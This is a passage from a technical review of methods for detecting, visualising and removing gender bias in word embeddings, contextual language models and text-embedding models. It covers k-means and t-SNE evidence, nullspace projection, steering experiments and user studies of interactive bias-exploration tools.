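In English, the k-means result depends on how many words the analyst includes. *Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) deleted the gender axis from a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia and found a match of 62% for the 500 most gendered words on each side and 68% for the top 1,000. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) used the same embedding with a different selection of words and found a match of 79%. A classifier with a curved boundary got 95% of Dawkins's words right.

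### Gender or topic?

These results show that a word's original lean can be predicted from directions other than the gender axis. Choosing extreme words can't explain this by itself, because extreme words would mix as thoroughly as any others if the other directions were unrelated to the lean. But a word's topic could make its lean predictable.

K-means may partly be separating sport from clothes and childcare. In the Google News embedding, the extreme words on the male side include *rookie*, *training camp*, *journeyman*, *teammates* and *knee surgery*, while those on the female side include *bra*, *breastfeeding*, *diets* and *sew*. Sports words would lie near one another even if women and men played every sport equally. Selecting the extremes makes it harder to separate gender from topic because it favours topics in which one gender dominates.

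The same objection applies to the neighbour correlations. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that *mathematician* and *geometry* both lean male but are similar for reasons unrelated to gender. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) similarly note in *Null It Out* that *chemist* will have many male-leaning neighbours as long as other scientific words lean male.

To separate topic from gender, an analyst could repeat the experiment with an axis between two unrelated words. The analyst would take the 500 words nearest each end, remove the axis from their vectors and run k-means. If the clusters still matched the two ends for 90% of the words, the result for gender would reflect how embeddings work in general. The analyst could also hold the topic fixed by training a classifier on words from every topic except sport, then testing whether it can tell male-leaning sports words from female-leaning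 ones. It could succeed only if different topics shared some sign of gender.

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, changed the text instead. They swapped gendered words such as *man* and *woman* in about half of the documents, chosen at random, in a newswire collection and in Wikipedia. They also swapped first names, using 2,500 male names paired with 2,500 female names of similar frequency. In the new text, *rookie* still appears near *teammates*, but it should appear about equally often near male and female words. If gender held the clusters together, the clusters should disappear in an embedding trained on this text.

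The clusters weakened but did not disappear. Hall Maudslay and colleagues used the V-measure, which is 0 when clusters are unrelated to the words' original lean and 1 when they match it perfectly. It fell by 58% to 0.42 for newswire, and by 39% to 0.61 for Wikipedia. Even after these falls, about 86% of the newswire words and 92% of the Wikipedia words would still be in the matching cluster, assuming the mistakes are spread evenly over the two clusters. A classifier could still recover the original lean of 88.9% of the words in the Wikipedia embedding.

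This suggests that topic accounts for much of the clustering that Gonen and Goldberg found, and gender for some of it. The split is uncertain because the swap was incomplete. Words such as *breastfeed* have no male counterpart, and arts and science words in the Wikipedia embedding still had significant gendered associations after the swap. Hall Maudslay and colleagues also ran k-means on the t-SNE maps rather than the full vectors, so t-SNE may have sharpened the clusters.

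Dawkins provides evidence that is harder to attribute to topic. Dawkins tested whether adjectives stereotypically applied to women, such as *lovely* and *hysterical*, were closer to stereotypically female occupations, such as *nurse* and *nanny*, than to male ones, such as *doctor* and *boss*. In the original GloVe embedding, their cosine similarity to the female occupations was higher by an average of 0.064. Deleting the gender axis reduced the adjectives' association with words such as *she* and *he* to zero, but this difference only fell to 0.047. *Hysterical* and *nanny* have no obvious topic in common, so a shared association with women is a more likely explanation. But some of the other adjectives, such as *affectionate*, could describe a nanny's work.

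### Deleting more directions

If gender information lies in many directions, deleting more of them might remove it. Kresin and colleagues tested this in 2026 on GloVe, word2vec and FastText embeddings. They applied PCA to the differences between gendered pairs and deleted the leading components one after another.

Deleting the first component brought direct bias close to zero in all three embeddings, and deleting more components made almost no further difference. This is largely true by definition, because the first component is the gender axis or very close to it. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as the researchers deleted more components. Deleting any one component by itself had little effect on WEAT scores, so the associations WEAT measures don't lie mainly along any one of these directions.

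Each further deletion also altered the embedding more. Kresin and colleagues measured how far the average vector moved and how many of its nearest neighbours each word kept. The first measure is bound to grow, because deleting k perpendicular components moves a vector v by

$$\sqrt{(v \cdot u_1)^2 + \dots + (v \cdot u_k)^2}$$

and every new term can only add to the sum. The loss of neighbours is more informative, since it means that the deletions changed which words the embedding treats as similar. Kresin and colleagues conclude that there is no best number of components to delete, because the balance between removing bias and keeping meaning depends on the embedding and on the measure of bias.

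### Maps with mixed colours

Two methods from 2020 produced t-SNE maps in which male-leaning and female-leaning words no longer formed separate groups, and their developers presented these maps as evidence that the methods worked.

Wang and colleagues suspected that word frequency changes the direction of the gender axis. When they repeated sentences containing *boy* and retrained GloVe, the length of the difference vector between *boy* and *girl* changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for *man* and *woman*. Their method, Double-Hard Debias, therefore removes a frequency-related component before the gender component. On their map of the 500 most male and 500 most female words, the two colours mix more than with any other method they tried, which they interpret as a sign that the vectors encode less gender information. The k-means match fell from 100% to 55.5% with GloVe and from 99.3% to 52.3%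 with word2vec.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because the researchers used the same measure to choose which component to delete and to show that the method worked. Their program tried deleting each of the leading components in turn and chose the one that gave the lowest k-means match for the 500 most male and 500 most female words. The WEAT effect size for career and family, which they had not used to choose the component, was 1.81 in the original GloVe embedding, 1.55 after ordinary debiasing and 1.53 after Double-Hard Debias. Male names were still strongly associated with careers, even though the map of the embedding looked well mixed.

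Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection, which learns from the data which directions to delete. The method trains a linear classifier, one with a flat boundary, to predict whether words lean male, lean female or are neutral. It then deletes the direction the classifier relies on and repeats the process on what remains. Learned directions worked much better than hand-picked ones. After the method had deleted ten of them, a linear classifier could recover gender for 54.4% of the words, compared with 80.7% after deleting ten differences between pairs such as *she* and *he*.

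Their t-SNE maps show the 2,000 most male and 2,000 most female words after 0, 3, 18 and 35 rounds, and by the end the colours are thoroughly mixed. In the full space, the V-measure of the k-means clusters fell from 100% to 0.31%, and a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. None of the three WEAT tests was still significant. The embedding's correlation with people's judgements of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489, so deleting dozens of directions doesn't always damage an embedding.

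A small neural network could still recover the original lean of 85% of the words. The correlation between a profession's original lean and that of its neighbours was still 0.734, down from 0.852. Ravfogel and colleagues report both results and say that their method, iterative nullspace projection, protects only against linear classifiers. Dawkins's test of adjectives and occupations also found a significant association after the projection, though the difference in cosine had fallen to 0.017.

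### Why mixed colours don't prove that gender is gone

t-SNE places words by their nearest neighbours, and a clear sign of gender may be too small to affect which words are neighbours. Suppose one number in each 300-number vector is 0.05 for female-leaning words and −0.05 for male-leaning ones, and the rest have nothing to do with gender. Two words that lean opposite ways differ by 0.1 in that number, which adds 0.01 to their squared distance. For unrelated words, squared distances typically range from about 1.8 to 2.2, so the extra 0.01 hardly matters and the colours will mix. A classifier that checks the one number will still be right every time.

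K-means can miss gender for a similar reason. It picks the split that makes both clusters as compact as possible, so if words differ more by topic or frequency than by gender, it splits them that way. For example, in *MDR Cluster-Debias*, Du and Joseph (2020) deleted a single direction, found by applying PCA to the words nearest to *he* and *she*. The k-means match fell to 53%, close to chance, but a classifier with a curved boundary still classified 80% of the words correctly. The correlation between professions' original lean and their neighbours fell from 0.82 to 0.74.

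Gender information can also remain when no flat boundary separates female-leaning words from male-leaning ones. For example, female-leaning words could lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and male-leaning words at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so subtracting one average from the other gives no gender axis, and no straight line separates the groups. But multiplying a word's two coordinates gives 1 for every female-leaning word and −1 for every male-leaning one. A neural network can learn such a rule, which may be how one recovered gender after iterative nullspace projection.

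When one classifier fails to detect bias, another may succeed. After iterative nullspace projection, Ravfogel and colleagues found that a support vector machine with a curved boundary did no better than chance, while their neural network reached 85% accuracy. Dawkins later got 74.8% with the same type of support vector machine. In another of their experiments, Du and Joseph reshaped the embedding before deleting a direction. This brought both k-means and the classifier close to chance, but the WEAT for career and family was still highly significant.

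Later work on GloVe embeddings supports this caution. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022) reports that nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender after up to 30 directions were deleted. *Shielded Representations* (2023) introduced a method for deleting nonlinear information and found that all the competing methods it tested stopped linear classifiers but not nonlinear ones. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) describes removing nonlinear information as still largely an open problem.

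Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) proved in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that gender information can be removed completely under certain conditions. They train one network to produce a new vector that is statistically independent of gender, and a second network to rebuild the original from the new vector and a gender label. If both succeed perfectly, no classifier of any kind can recover gender from the new vector, which keeps all the other information in the original. In practice, training only approximates this result.

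The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of gender. Simai and colleagues call this assumption idealised, because when the two are entangled, no method can erase all of one and keep all of the other. They are clearly entangled in word embeddings. *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of *bride* and *bridegroom*, whose vectors contain information about weddings as well as gender. *Rookie* and *training camp* lean male largely because the news covers men's sport more than women's. As long as their vectors encode their connection to sport, a classifier can use it to guess which way they lean.

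## Can the same plots be drawn for language models?

An axis plot needs one vector for each word, but language models such as BERT and Llama produce a new vector every time a word occurs. They process text in layers, 12 in the basic version of BERT and 40 in some larger models, and each layer recalculates the vector using the surrounding words. To plot *nurse* as a single dot, the analyst has to choose which sentences to use, which layer to take the vectors from, and how to average them.

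### One dot for *nurse*

These invented projections, with positive numbers toward *she*, show how each choice could move the dot:

| Text given to the model | Layer 5 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| "She is a nurse" | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| "He is a nurse" | 0.08 | −0.12 |

If the analyst uses the two full sentences equally often, *nurse* lands at 0.11 at either layer. If the analyst instead averages over real sentences, and nine in ten are about women, the dot moves to 0.9 × 0.34 − 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.29 at layer 25, but only to 0.13 at layer 5. Averaging over real text brings back the effect of the proportion of women among the nurses people write about, which balanced templates remove. Both methods are valid, and the choice depends on whether the analyst wants to include that effect.

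A word's vector also depends on the type of model. BERT uses the words on both sides, so in "The nurse said she was tired" the vector for *nurse* can reflect *she*. Llama and most chatbots process text from left to right, so their vector for *nurse* isn't affected by the words after it. Models also split some words into pieces, such as *hairdresser* into *hair* and *dresser*, and the analyst has to average the pieces' vectors or choose one.

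A word's gender association in a middle layer can even be the opposite of the one in the model's answer. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, using pictures of workers whose gender was unclear. For florists, preschool teachers and hairdressers, the female association grew through the early layers and then levelled off, but the models could still answer *male* for female-stereotyped jobs.

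### Early attempts with ELMo and BERT

In 2019, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues applied principal component analysis to vectors from ELMo, an early contextual model, to find the part that represents gender. In 2022, Dusi, Arici and colleagues tried to map 1,678 job titles in *Graphical Identification of Gender Bias in BERT with a Weakly Supervised Approach*. They gave BERT each title without a surrounding sentence and took the title's vector of 768 numbers.

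Ordinary PCA showed no gender pattern, so the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate 102 gendered words, such as *mother* and *brother*. They kept the 50 numbers that the classifier weighted most heavily, fitted PCA to the gendered words using only those numbers, and placed the job titles on the resulting two dimensions. The result is a cross between an axis plot and a map, because the analyst selects for gender before PCA computes the directions.

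To check the plot, they had BERT fill in the blank in 12 sentences such as "___ is a nurse" and subtracted the probability of *he* from that of *she*. The correlation between these scores and the horizontal position was 0.42, compared with 0.09 for ordinary PCA. It was 0.39 when they kept 100 numbers but only 0.04 when they kept 300 or two, so the method depends heavily on how many numbers the analyst chooses to keep. Some of the most extreme job titles, such as *policewoman* and *chairman*, are also explicitly gendered.

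A second plot, of 60 occupations, is a better test because its most extreme jobs, such as *receptionist* and *carpenter*, don't name a gender. The plot's correlation with employment figures was 0.56, compared with 0.24 for ordinary PCA and 0.59 for the fill-in-the-blank scores. With only 60 jobs, the 95% confidence interval around 0.56 runs from about 0.36 to 0.71, so the plot may be noticeably better or worse than the fill-in-the-blank scores.

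### When the sentence says the plumber is a woman

A contextual model could in principle move *plumber* toward the female side when the sentence is about a woman. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) tested this in Dutch in *Is She Even Relevant?*. They trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 books, about 26 million words, and built a gender axis by training a support vector machine on the vectors of gendered words in real sentences. They left out *zij* because it means both "she" and "they". After about 20 passes through the books, the classifier sorted the gendered words with about 92% accuracy.

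The researchers then generated 5,148 sentences such as *De vrouw is een loodgieter* ("The woman is a plumber") and projected the job word's vector from the last layer onto the axis. They counted a projection as correct if it fell on the side that matched the subject's gender. This happened in 82.5% of sentences where the subject had the gender of most Dutch workers in that job, and in 43.7% of the others.

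Many Dutch job words have a female form, such as *directrice* for *directeur* ("director"), and these forms account for much of the success with female subjects. For women in mostly male jobs, accuracy was 83% with the female form and 9% with the unmarked form. If we convert the accuracies for unmarked forms into the share of job words on the male side, the subject seems to make almost no difference:

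| Unmarked job words | Male subject | Female subject |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs done mostly by men | 93% on the male side | 91% on the male side |
| Jobs done mostly by women | 40% on the male side | 40% on the male side |

However, these figures only show which side of zero a word falls on. *Loodgieter* could move a long way toward the female side when the subject is a woman and still count as male. The position of zero is also doubtful. The classifier's boundary is where w · x + b = 0, but Klein and colleagues give the projection as w · x, without the constant b. Unless b is close to zero, some words will fall on the opposite side from where the classifier would put them. A line joining each job's dot for a male subject to its dot for a female subject would show how far the subject's gender moves the word, wherever zero is.

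The model was also small, and the researchers used only its last layer. BERT uses that layer to predict words, so the layer may reflect the job word itself more than the subject. Klein and colleagues recommend comparing layers to help separate the effect of female endings from that of stereotypes.

### First names in four larger models

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) built gender axes for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*. They used nine of the ten word pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues, leaving out *Mary* and *John*. For each word they took 3,000 Wikipedia sentences, then swapped the word for its partner to make 3,000 more. The averages for *she* and *he* therefore come from sentences that differ only in the swapped words, so a difference in topic can't create the axis.

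The first principal component explained between 32% and 42% of the variance. The Responsibly library would reject all four axes, since it requires this component to explain at least half. An and colleagues instead checked how much information about gender the axis keeps. A classifier that used Llama's full vectors for 470 first names predicted the more common gender of each name's bearers 75.5% of the time, and one that used only the projections onto the axis did so 75.2% of the time. With projections onto a random direction, accuracy was 47%. For Mistral, accuracy fell from 74.0% with the full vectors to 67.8% with the projections, so its axis loses more of the information about gender.

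The researchers then gave the models text of the form "[Name] is a nurse. Is [name] male or female?" and projected both mentions of the name. These models process text from left to right, so only the second mention can reflect the job. Jobs done mostly by women moved the name toward the female side, and jobs done mostly by men toward the male side. In most of the models, names common to both sexes moved more than strongly male or female ones. So context does move the dots here. However, this test measures how a job affects a name, while the Dutch test measured how a subject affects a job.

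### Plotting the gender a model infers for its user

A model may also represent the person who is typing. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) looked for such representations in Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B. They wrote 2,500 messages in which users stated their gender, race and class, and trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict these attributes from the vector at the end of the message. Many messages also described another person, such as a rich neighbour, so that the classifier would learn to distinguish the user from people the user mentions.

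The best layer was the 20th of 40 in Magistral and the 33rd of 40 in Qwen3, so comparing models at the same layer number would be unfair. At their best layers, the three larger models scored above 0.98 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

The researchers then applied the gender classifier to messages that mentioned an occupation. They averaged the results over 25 messages for each of 50 jobs and plotted the averages against the share of women in each job in US statistics. The rank correlation was 0.87 for Qwen3, 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.79 for Magistral. But one of the messages reads "I work as a nanny, preparing healthy meals and snacks for the children", so some of a job's gender association may come from the cooking and childcare. Messages that name only the job would separate the effect of the job title from the effect of the tasks described.

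Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also used the 59 words from the survey by Kozlowski and colleagues. These are the shares of word pairs that each model put in the same order from feminine to masculine as the people surveyed, counting only pairs that people had rated clearly differently:

| Model | Occupations | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral | 97.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 | 95.7% | 87.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 85.1% | 75.8% |
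| OLMo2 | 68.1% | 84.8% |

Magistral did best on occupations and worst on sports, so an axis that works for jobs can still be unreliable for other words. OLMo's training text is public, so the model's associations could also be compared with the text. In a sample of that text, the share of women among the people described as doing each job had a correlation of 0.80 with the job's gender lean in the model.

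All of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and inspect their layers. Outside researchers can't draw the same plots for closed models such as GPT-5, because they see only the models' answers.

### Text-embedding models used for search

Search and recommendation systems often use text-embedding models, which turn a whole query or document into one vector. With these models, the analyst no longer has to choose a layer, but the wording still matters. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) plotted about 60 occupations in nine models. Six were search products from AI21, Amazon, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Cohere, OpenAI and Voyage AI, and a seventh was a small search model from the Technical University of Darmstadt. The other two were BERT-large and Llama 2 70B.

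*Nurse* leaned female and *captain* leaned male in several of the models. But in Cohere's model, *lawyer*, *accountant* and *cleaner* were closer to *man* than to *woman* and closer to *girl* than to *boy*. *Sheriff* was among the most female jobs in BAAI's model, but the researchers gave that model English words, and the "zh" in its name means it is the version for Chinese text.

In Llama 2, every occupation leaned female, including *construction worker*. This need not mean that the model associates all work with women. Vectors from language models tend to point in similar directions, as if each were the sum of a shared part m and a part u of its own. The projection is then

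$$w \cdot g = m \cdot g + u \cdot g$$

The first term is the same for every word. If it is large and positive, all the dots land on the female side. Subtracting the average vector of a large, varied sample of words removes this shared term, so the plot shows which jobs lean more female than words in general. The shared term wouldn't explain why *construction worker* is one of the most female jobs in Llama 2, since shifting every word by the same amount doesn't change their order.

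*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) shows how much centring can matter. Yadav measured the similarity between men's and women's biographies within each of 28 professions, using versions of two multilingual models, LaBSE and E5. The average cosine was 0.78 in the basic E5 model but 0.60 in a version trained to imitate it, which suggested that the second version separates men and women more. After Yadav centred the vectors or removed their leading principal components, the difference was unstable and sometimes reversed. The second version may spread all biographies further apart, regardless of gender. Comparing men's biographies with other men's would help to check this.

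Yadav also corrected a common statistical mistake. An early version of the analysis treated up to 290 million pairs of biographies as independent, although each biography appears in thousands of pairs and the real sample is far smaller. This made a difference in cosine of only 0.0046 look overwhelmingly significant. Plotting thousands of sentences built from a few dozen job words risks the same mistake.

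*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* used WEAT to find stereotyped associations in two newer models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. The paper also plots each of the 40 synthetic job postings behind that result as a dot. The half that use words such as *competitive* and *decisive* lay further toward male words than the half that use words such as *collaborative* and *supportive*. The researchers chose this vocabulary from existing lists of masculine and feminine wording, so the plots show that the models reproduce a known contrast, not how real postings are distributed.

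Training on job data doesn't necessarily weaken such associations. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) adapted the MPNet model to match jobs with skills, and the link between gender and occupation stayed about as strong on one test and grew stronger on another. The form of a job title also matters in languages that mark gender. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) found that a multilingual E5 model ranks similar jobs differently for *abogado* and *abogada*, the masculine and feminine Spanish words for "lawyer".

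### Can the model do without the direction?

An analyst may find a direction that reveals gender but has no effect on what the model writes. Suppose a vector has two numbers, both 1 in sentences about women and −1 in sentences about men, and the model's answer depends only on the second. An axis along the first number separates the sentences perfectly, but deleting that number doesn't change the answer. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to alter the vector along it while the model is running and see whether the output changes.

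Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, did this with eight models: Qwen 1.8B and 7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Granite-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. They asked each model which gender a sentence described and subtracted the probability of male words from that of female words. They then compared two ways of finding a gender axis. One subtracts the average vector for male answers from the average for female answers. The other measures both from the average of neutral sentences and gives more weight to sentences with more one-sided answers. Finally, they changed the vector h at one layer to

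$$h' = h + \lambda\,(h \cdot g)\,g$$

where g is the axis at unit length. When λ is −1, this deletes the gender component. In the table, "gender score" is the typical size of the gap between the two probabilities, so 0 means that the model's answers no longer favour either gender.

| Model and axis | Correlation of projection with answers | Gender score before | Gender score after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
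| Llama-3.1-8B, simple averages | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weighted | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, simple averages | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, weighted | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

Cyberey and colleagues consider the correlation a good guide to how well deletion will work. But the two axes from simple averages have similar correlations, and deleting one hardly affected Llama while deleting the other almost eliminated the preference in Mistral-Nemo. A plot of projections against answers would look convincing for both models, and the difference appears only after deleting the axes.

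The score doesn't only measure bias, because many of the sentences state whether they describe a woman or a man. For those sentences, a lower score means the model has become worse at a question with a correct answer. A second task avoids this problem by having the model fill in a pronoun in sentences such as one about a surgeon reassuring a patient. In Qwen-1.8B, most projections were on the female side even where the answers leaned male, so the researchers centred the vectors on the average of a sample of these sentences. Setting λ to −2, which flips the gender component instead of deleting it, then turned the plot of answers into a mirror image of the original. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction when it chooses pronouns.

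They also asked Qwen-1.8B what people with various first names do for a living. Deleting the gender component narrowed the gap between male and female names for most of the common answers in technology and healthcare. The largest gaps had been for *software engineer*, *product manager*, *nurse* and *doctor*.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti instead added their gender direction to the vectors. When they asked a model whether the user's name was more likely to be Luna or Max, its answers shifted steadily as they added more. They also report that models give stereotyped career advice and conclude that the internal representations shape this advice. However, they did not alter the direction in the career experiments, so those results don't show that it caused the advice.

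Adding a direction gives weaker evidence than deleting it, because a large addition can produce vectors that never occur with ordinary text. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) varies the steering strength from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2 to see how a model's decisions respond to gender and race. A useful control is a change of the same size along a random direction, since any disturbance may alter the output.

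If deletion has no effect, the model may still use gender information from elsewhere in the vector. Klein and colleagues could identify gender 77% of the time from the most informative of their 768 numbers alone, yet accuracy stayed above 92% when they removed that number. Iterative nullspace projection deletes many directions for this reason. A single deletion that has an effect shows that the model uses that direction, but to show that the model doesn't use gender at all, an analyst would have to rule out every other direction.

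## Do interactive plots help people find bias?

Interactive tools redraw a plot of an embedding whenever the user changes the axes, the words or the debiasing method. In one controlled test, people picked out the right words more accurately on such a plot, with axes chosen for the question, than on a t-SNE map, but none of the questions concerned gender. The evidence for most other tools is the opinions of a few users, often specialists, who had no task with a right answer.

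### Professions in Wikipedia and on Twitter

The Parallax tool can plot professions on separate axes for male and female pronouns. The user types a formula for each axis, such as the average of *she* and *her*. When Molino and colleagues made this plot from a 50-dimensional GloVe embedding of Wikipedia and newswire text, *nurse*, *dancer* and *maid* lay toward the female axis, and *boss*, *captain* and *commander* lay toward the male one.

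The same formulas work in a second embedding, even one with a different number of dimensions, because each cosine compares two vectors from the same embedding. Parallax plots each profession once per embedding and joins the two points with a line. Molino and colleagues compared the Wikipedia embedding with one trained on 2 billion tweets. In the Twitter embedding, *chef* and *doctor* were closer to the male axis, and *dancer* and *secretary* were closer to the diagonal, where a word is equally close to both sets of pronouns.

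To keep the plot readable, the researchers showed only lines longer than 0.05. Three invented professions show what this does:

| Profession | Male and female cosines, Wikipedia | Male and female cosines, Twitter | Length of line | Shift toward male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.56, 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.56, 0.51 | 0.08 | 0 |
| C | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.53, 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

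B has the longest line, but its gender lean is the same in both embeddings. C has shifted toward the male side, but the filter hides it. Molino and colleagues rightly call the lines that slope downward the most interesting, since those words move closer to one axis and away from the other. They add that proving a shift would require a permutation test, and that the plot can be used to choose which words to test.

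### Gender, race and religion on parallel axes

*WordBias* (Ghai, Hoque and Mueller, 2021) presents a tool for finding words associated with combinations of groups, such as poor women. It draws parallel axes for gender, race, religion, age and economic status. Each word is a line, and the point where it crosses an axis shows how much closer the word is to one group's words than to the other's. When the user drags the mouse over the *female* end of the gender axis and the *poor* end of the economic status axis, the tool lists the words whose lines pass through both. In the Google News embedding, these include *eviction*, *microloans* and *witchcraft*.

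Scores vary more on some axes than on others, so the tool can convert them to percentiles. This makes the axes comparable but can make a negligible association look strong. If nearly every score on an axis is close to zero, a word at 0.01 could be in the 90th percentile. Ghai and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the other scales too.

Having only two ends per axis causes other errors. On the race axis, which runs from Black to white, *asian* appears on the white side. The method can also miss terms such as *hair weaves*, which people associate with Black women but not strongly with Black people or women in general.

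### Watching and adjusting debiasing

*VERB* (Rathore, Dev and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that animates debiasing one step at a time. The tool starts with a PCA view of the chosen words and rotates it until the gender axis is horizontal. It then deletes the gender component, which moves the words onto a vertical line, and a new PCA view spreads them out again. The user can also select a word to see its nearest neighbours in the full embedding before and after debiasing. In one example, *receptionist* and *homemaker* are still close together after debiasing, as are *lawyer* and *engineer*. Gonen and Goldberg had measured the same pattern across thousands of words.

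*Fair Embedding Engine* (Kumar, Bhotia and Kumar, 2020) presents a Python library for programmers. One function reports a single word's direct bias and plots its neighbours, and another lists the most and least biased words in an embedding. The library covers only gender bias in English.

Debiasing can also be partial. Sugino and Itoh (2025), in *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, subtract only a fraction θ of a word's gender component:

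$$w' = w - \theta\,(w \cdot g)\,g$$

With θ = 0.7, the invented *nurse* would move from 0.24 to 0.07 on the gender axis instead of to zero. Sugino and Itoh applied this debiasing to nouns from Japanese Wikipedia in five categories, such as politics and sports. To see whether it had changed the words' meanings, they found the word whose original vector was nearest to each altered vector and had a classifier assign that word to a category. Heat maps show which categories the classifier confuses, and a line chart shows how accuracy and gender bias change with θ.

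The classifier was right for 94.9% of words before debiasing and 85.5% after full debiasing. The classifier was right for 93.3% when θ ranged from 0.7 for politics and business to 0.9 for sports and entertainment, but these settings leave 10% to 30% of each word's gender component in place. The method is not yet interactive, because the calculations were too slow for the interface that Sugino and Itoh had planned.

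### What the user studies tested

Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Sugino and Itoh report tests with users. The developers of the other three tools asked people to try or assess them. A separate study, *Visual Exploration of Indirect Bias in Language Models* (Louis-Alexandre and Waldner, 2023), compared a table and a t-SNE map of associations in BERT.

| Study | Participants | What they did | Comparison |
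|---|---|---|---|
| Molino and colleagues | 12 data scientists and machine-learning researchers | Answered eight questions with expert answer keys | Chosen axes against t-SNE |
| Louis-Alexandre and Waldner | 10 volunteers aged 22 to 25 | Explored associations and gave feedback | Five used the table, five the map |
| Rathore and colleagues | 3 workshop attendees, 2 graduate students, 2 industry researchers | Used VERB for hours or days and gave feedback | None |
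| Ghai and colleagues | 5 university faculty members | Watched a demonstration and gave interviews | None |

Molino and colleagues gave participants pairs of words such as *google* and *microsoft* or *nerd* and *geek*. For each pair, participants named five words related to both or five that set the two apart. They saw either a plot with the two words as axes or a t-SNE map with the two words highlighted. Participants were significantly more accurate with the plot that used the words as axes, and nine of the 12 preferred it.

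In half the questions, numbers replaced the words on the plot, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Accuracy fell, but people using the chosen axes without word labels still did better than people using t-SNE with word labels. This is good evidence that the positions on the axes helped.

The questions favoured the chosen axes, which display exactly the relationships participants had to find. A t-SNE map might do better if the task were to find groups of related words. The study didn't test PCA, and all participants already had experience with such plots. The analysis also appears to treat the 96 answers as independent, although each person gave eight, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

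People were less accurate without labels, which suggests that they answer partly from prior knowledge. Someone looking for bias in a gender plot may likewise pick out *nurse* because they expect to find it there.

In Louis-Alexandre and Waldner's map, each dot could be an occupation, placed near others with similar traits and coloured by its association with *female*. Some participants didn't understand the layout at first and made little use of it. They also had trouble finding particular occupations, because each name appeared only when the mouse was over its dot. The table was easier to understand at first. With both displays, participants found it hard to judge whether gender explained an association between two neutral things, such as a job and a drink.

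Participants found a link between champagne and France plausible but questioned one between engineers and homosexuality. Plausibility is a poor test for stereotypes, since a false result that matches a familiar stereotype will also seem plausible. The study didn't score participants' conclusions, so we don't know whether either display led to more accurate ones.

Feedback on VERB and WordBias was mostly positive. VERB's users wanted explanations of unfamiliar debiasing methods and side-by-side comparisons. Some experts found WordBias overwhelming at first, though a short tutorial helped. Neither study checked whether users found real biases they would otherwise have missed, or reported biases that weren't there.

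Sivaraman, Wu and Perer (2022) interviewed nine people who work with embeddings before building *Emblaze*, a tool for comparing them. All nine had mapped embeddings with methods such as t-SNE or UMAP, but several were sceptical of the results, and two worried about false clusters. One found t-SNE useful mainly when an embedding had already learned what they wanted, because they then knew how to interpret the clusters. Five examined nearest neighbours in the full embedding space, and two used axes such as *man* to *woman*.

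### People who don't program

Experts on discrimination often can't write the code that these analyses require. *A methodology to characterize bias and harmful stereotypes in natural language processing* (Alonso Alemany, Benotti and colleagues, 2022) presents EDIA, a tool developed in Argentina that lets these experts define axes by typing lists of words and look up the sentences in which a word appears.

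The researchers illustrate EDIA with a fictional case about nationality. An agency's software keeps misfiling business applications from Latin Americans. A data scientist plots professions on an axis with one term at each end, *Latin American* and *North American*, but can't make sense of some of the positions. A social scientist then builds longer lists that include *latino* and the names of nationalities. He drops *shop* from the plotted words because it is often short for *Photoshop*, and *capoeira trainer* because it is too rare. The professions' new positions match the errors in the software, which most often misfiles applications from hairdressers, bakers and dressmakers.

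Knowing the subject clearly helps the social scientist choose the words. But he keeps revising his lists until the plot matches errors he already knows about, so the match isn't independent evidence that the embedding causes those errors. He could test the final lists on applications he hasn't seen.

Alonso Alemany and colleagues also had two groups of users with different backgrounds explore biases with their method, and recorded what the users needed. These were case studies, and they list further usability studies as a next step.

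They also show why an English word list can't simply be translated. Of 16 English words, eight were closer to a list of feminine words than to a masculine one, but only five of their Spanish translations were. One reason is that the Spanish list uses the grammatically masculine *enfermero* for *nurse*.

### How exploring freely produces striking examples

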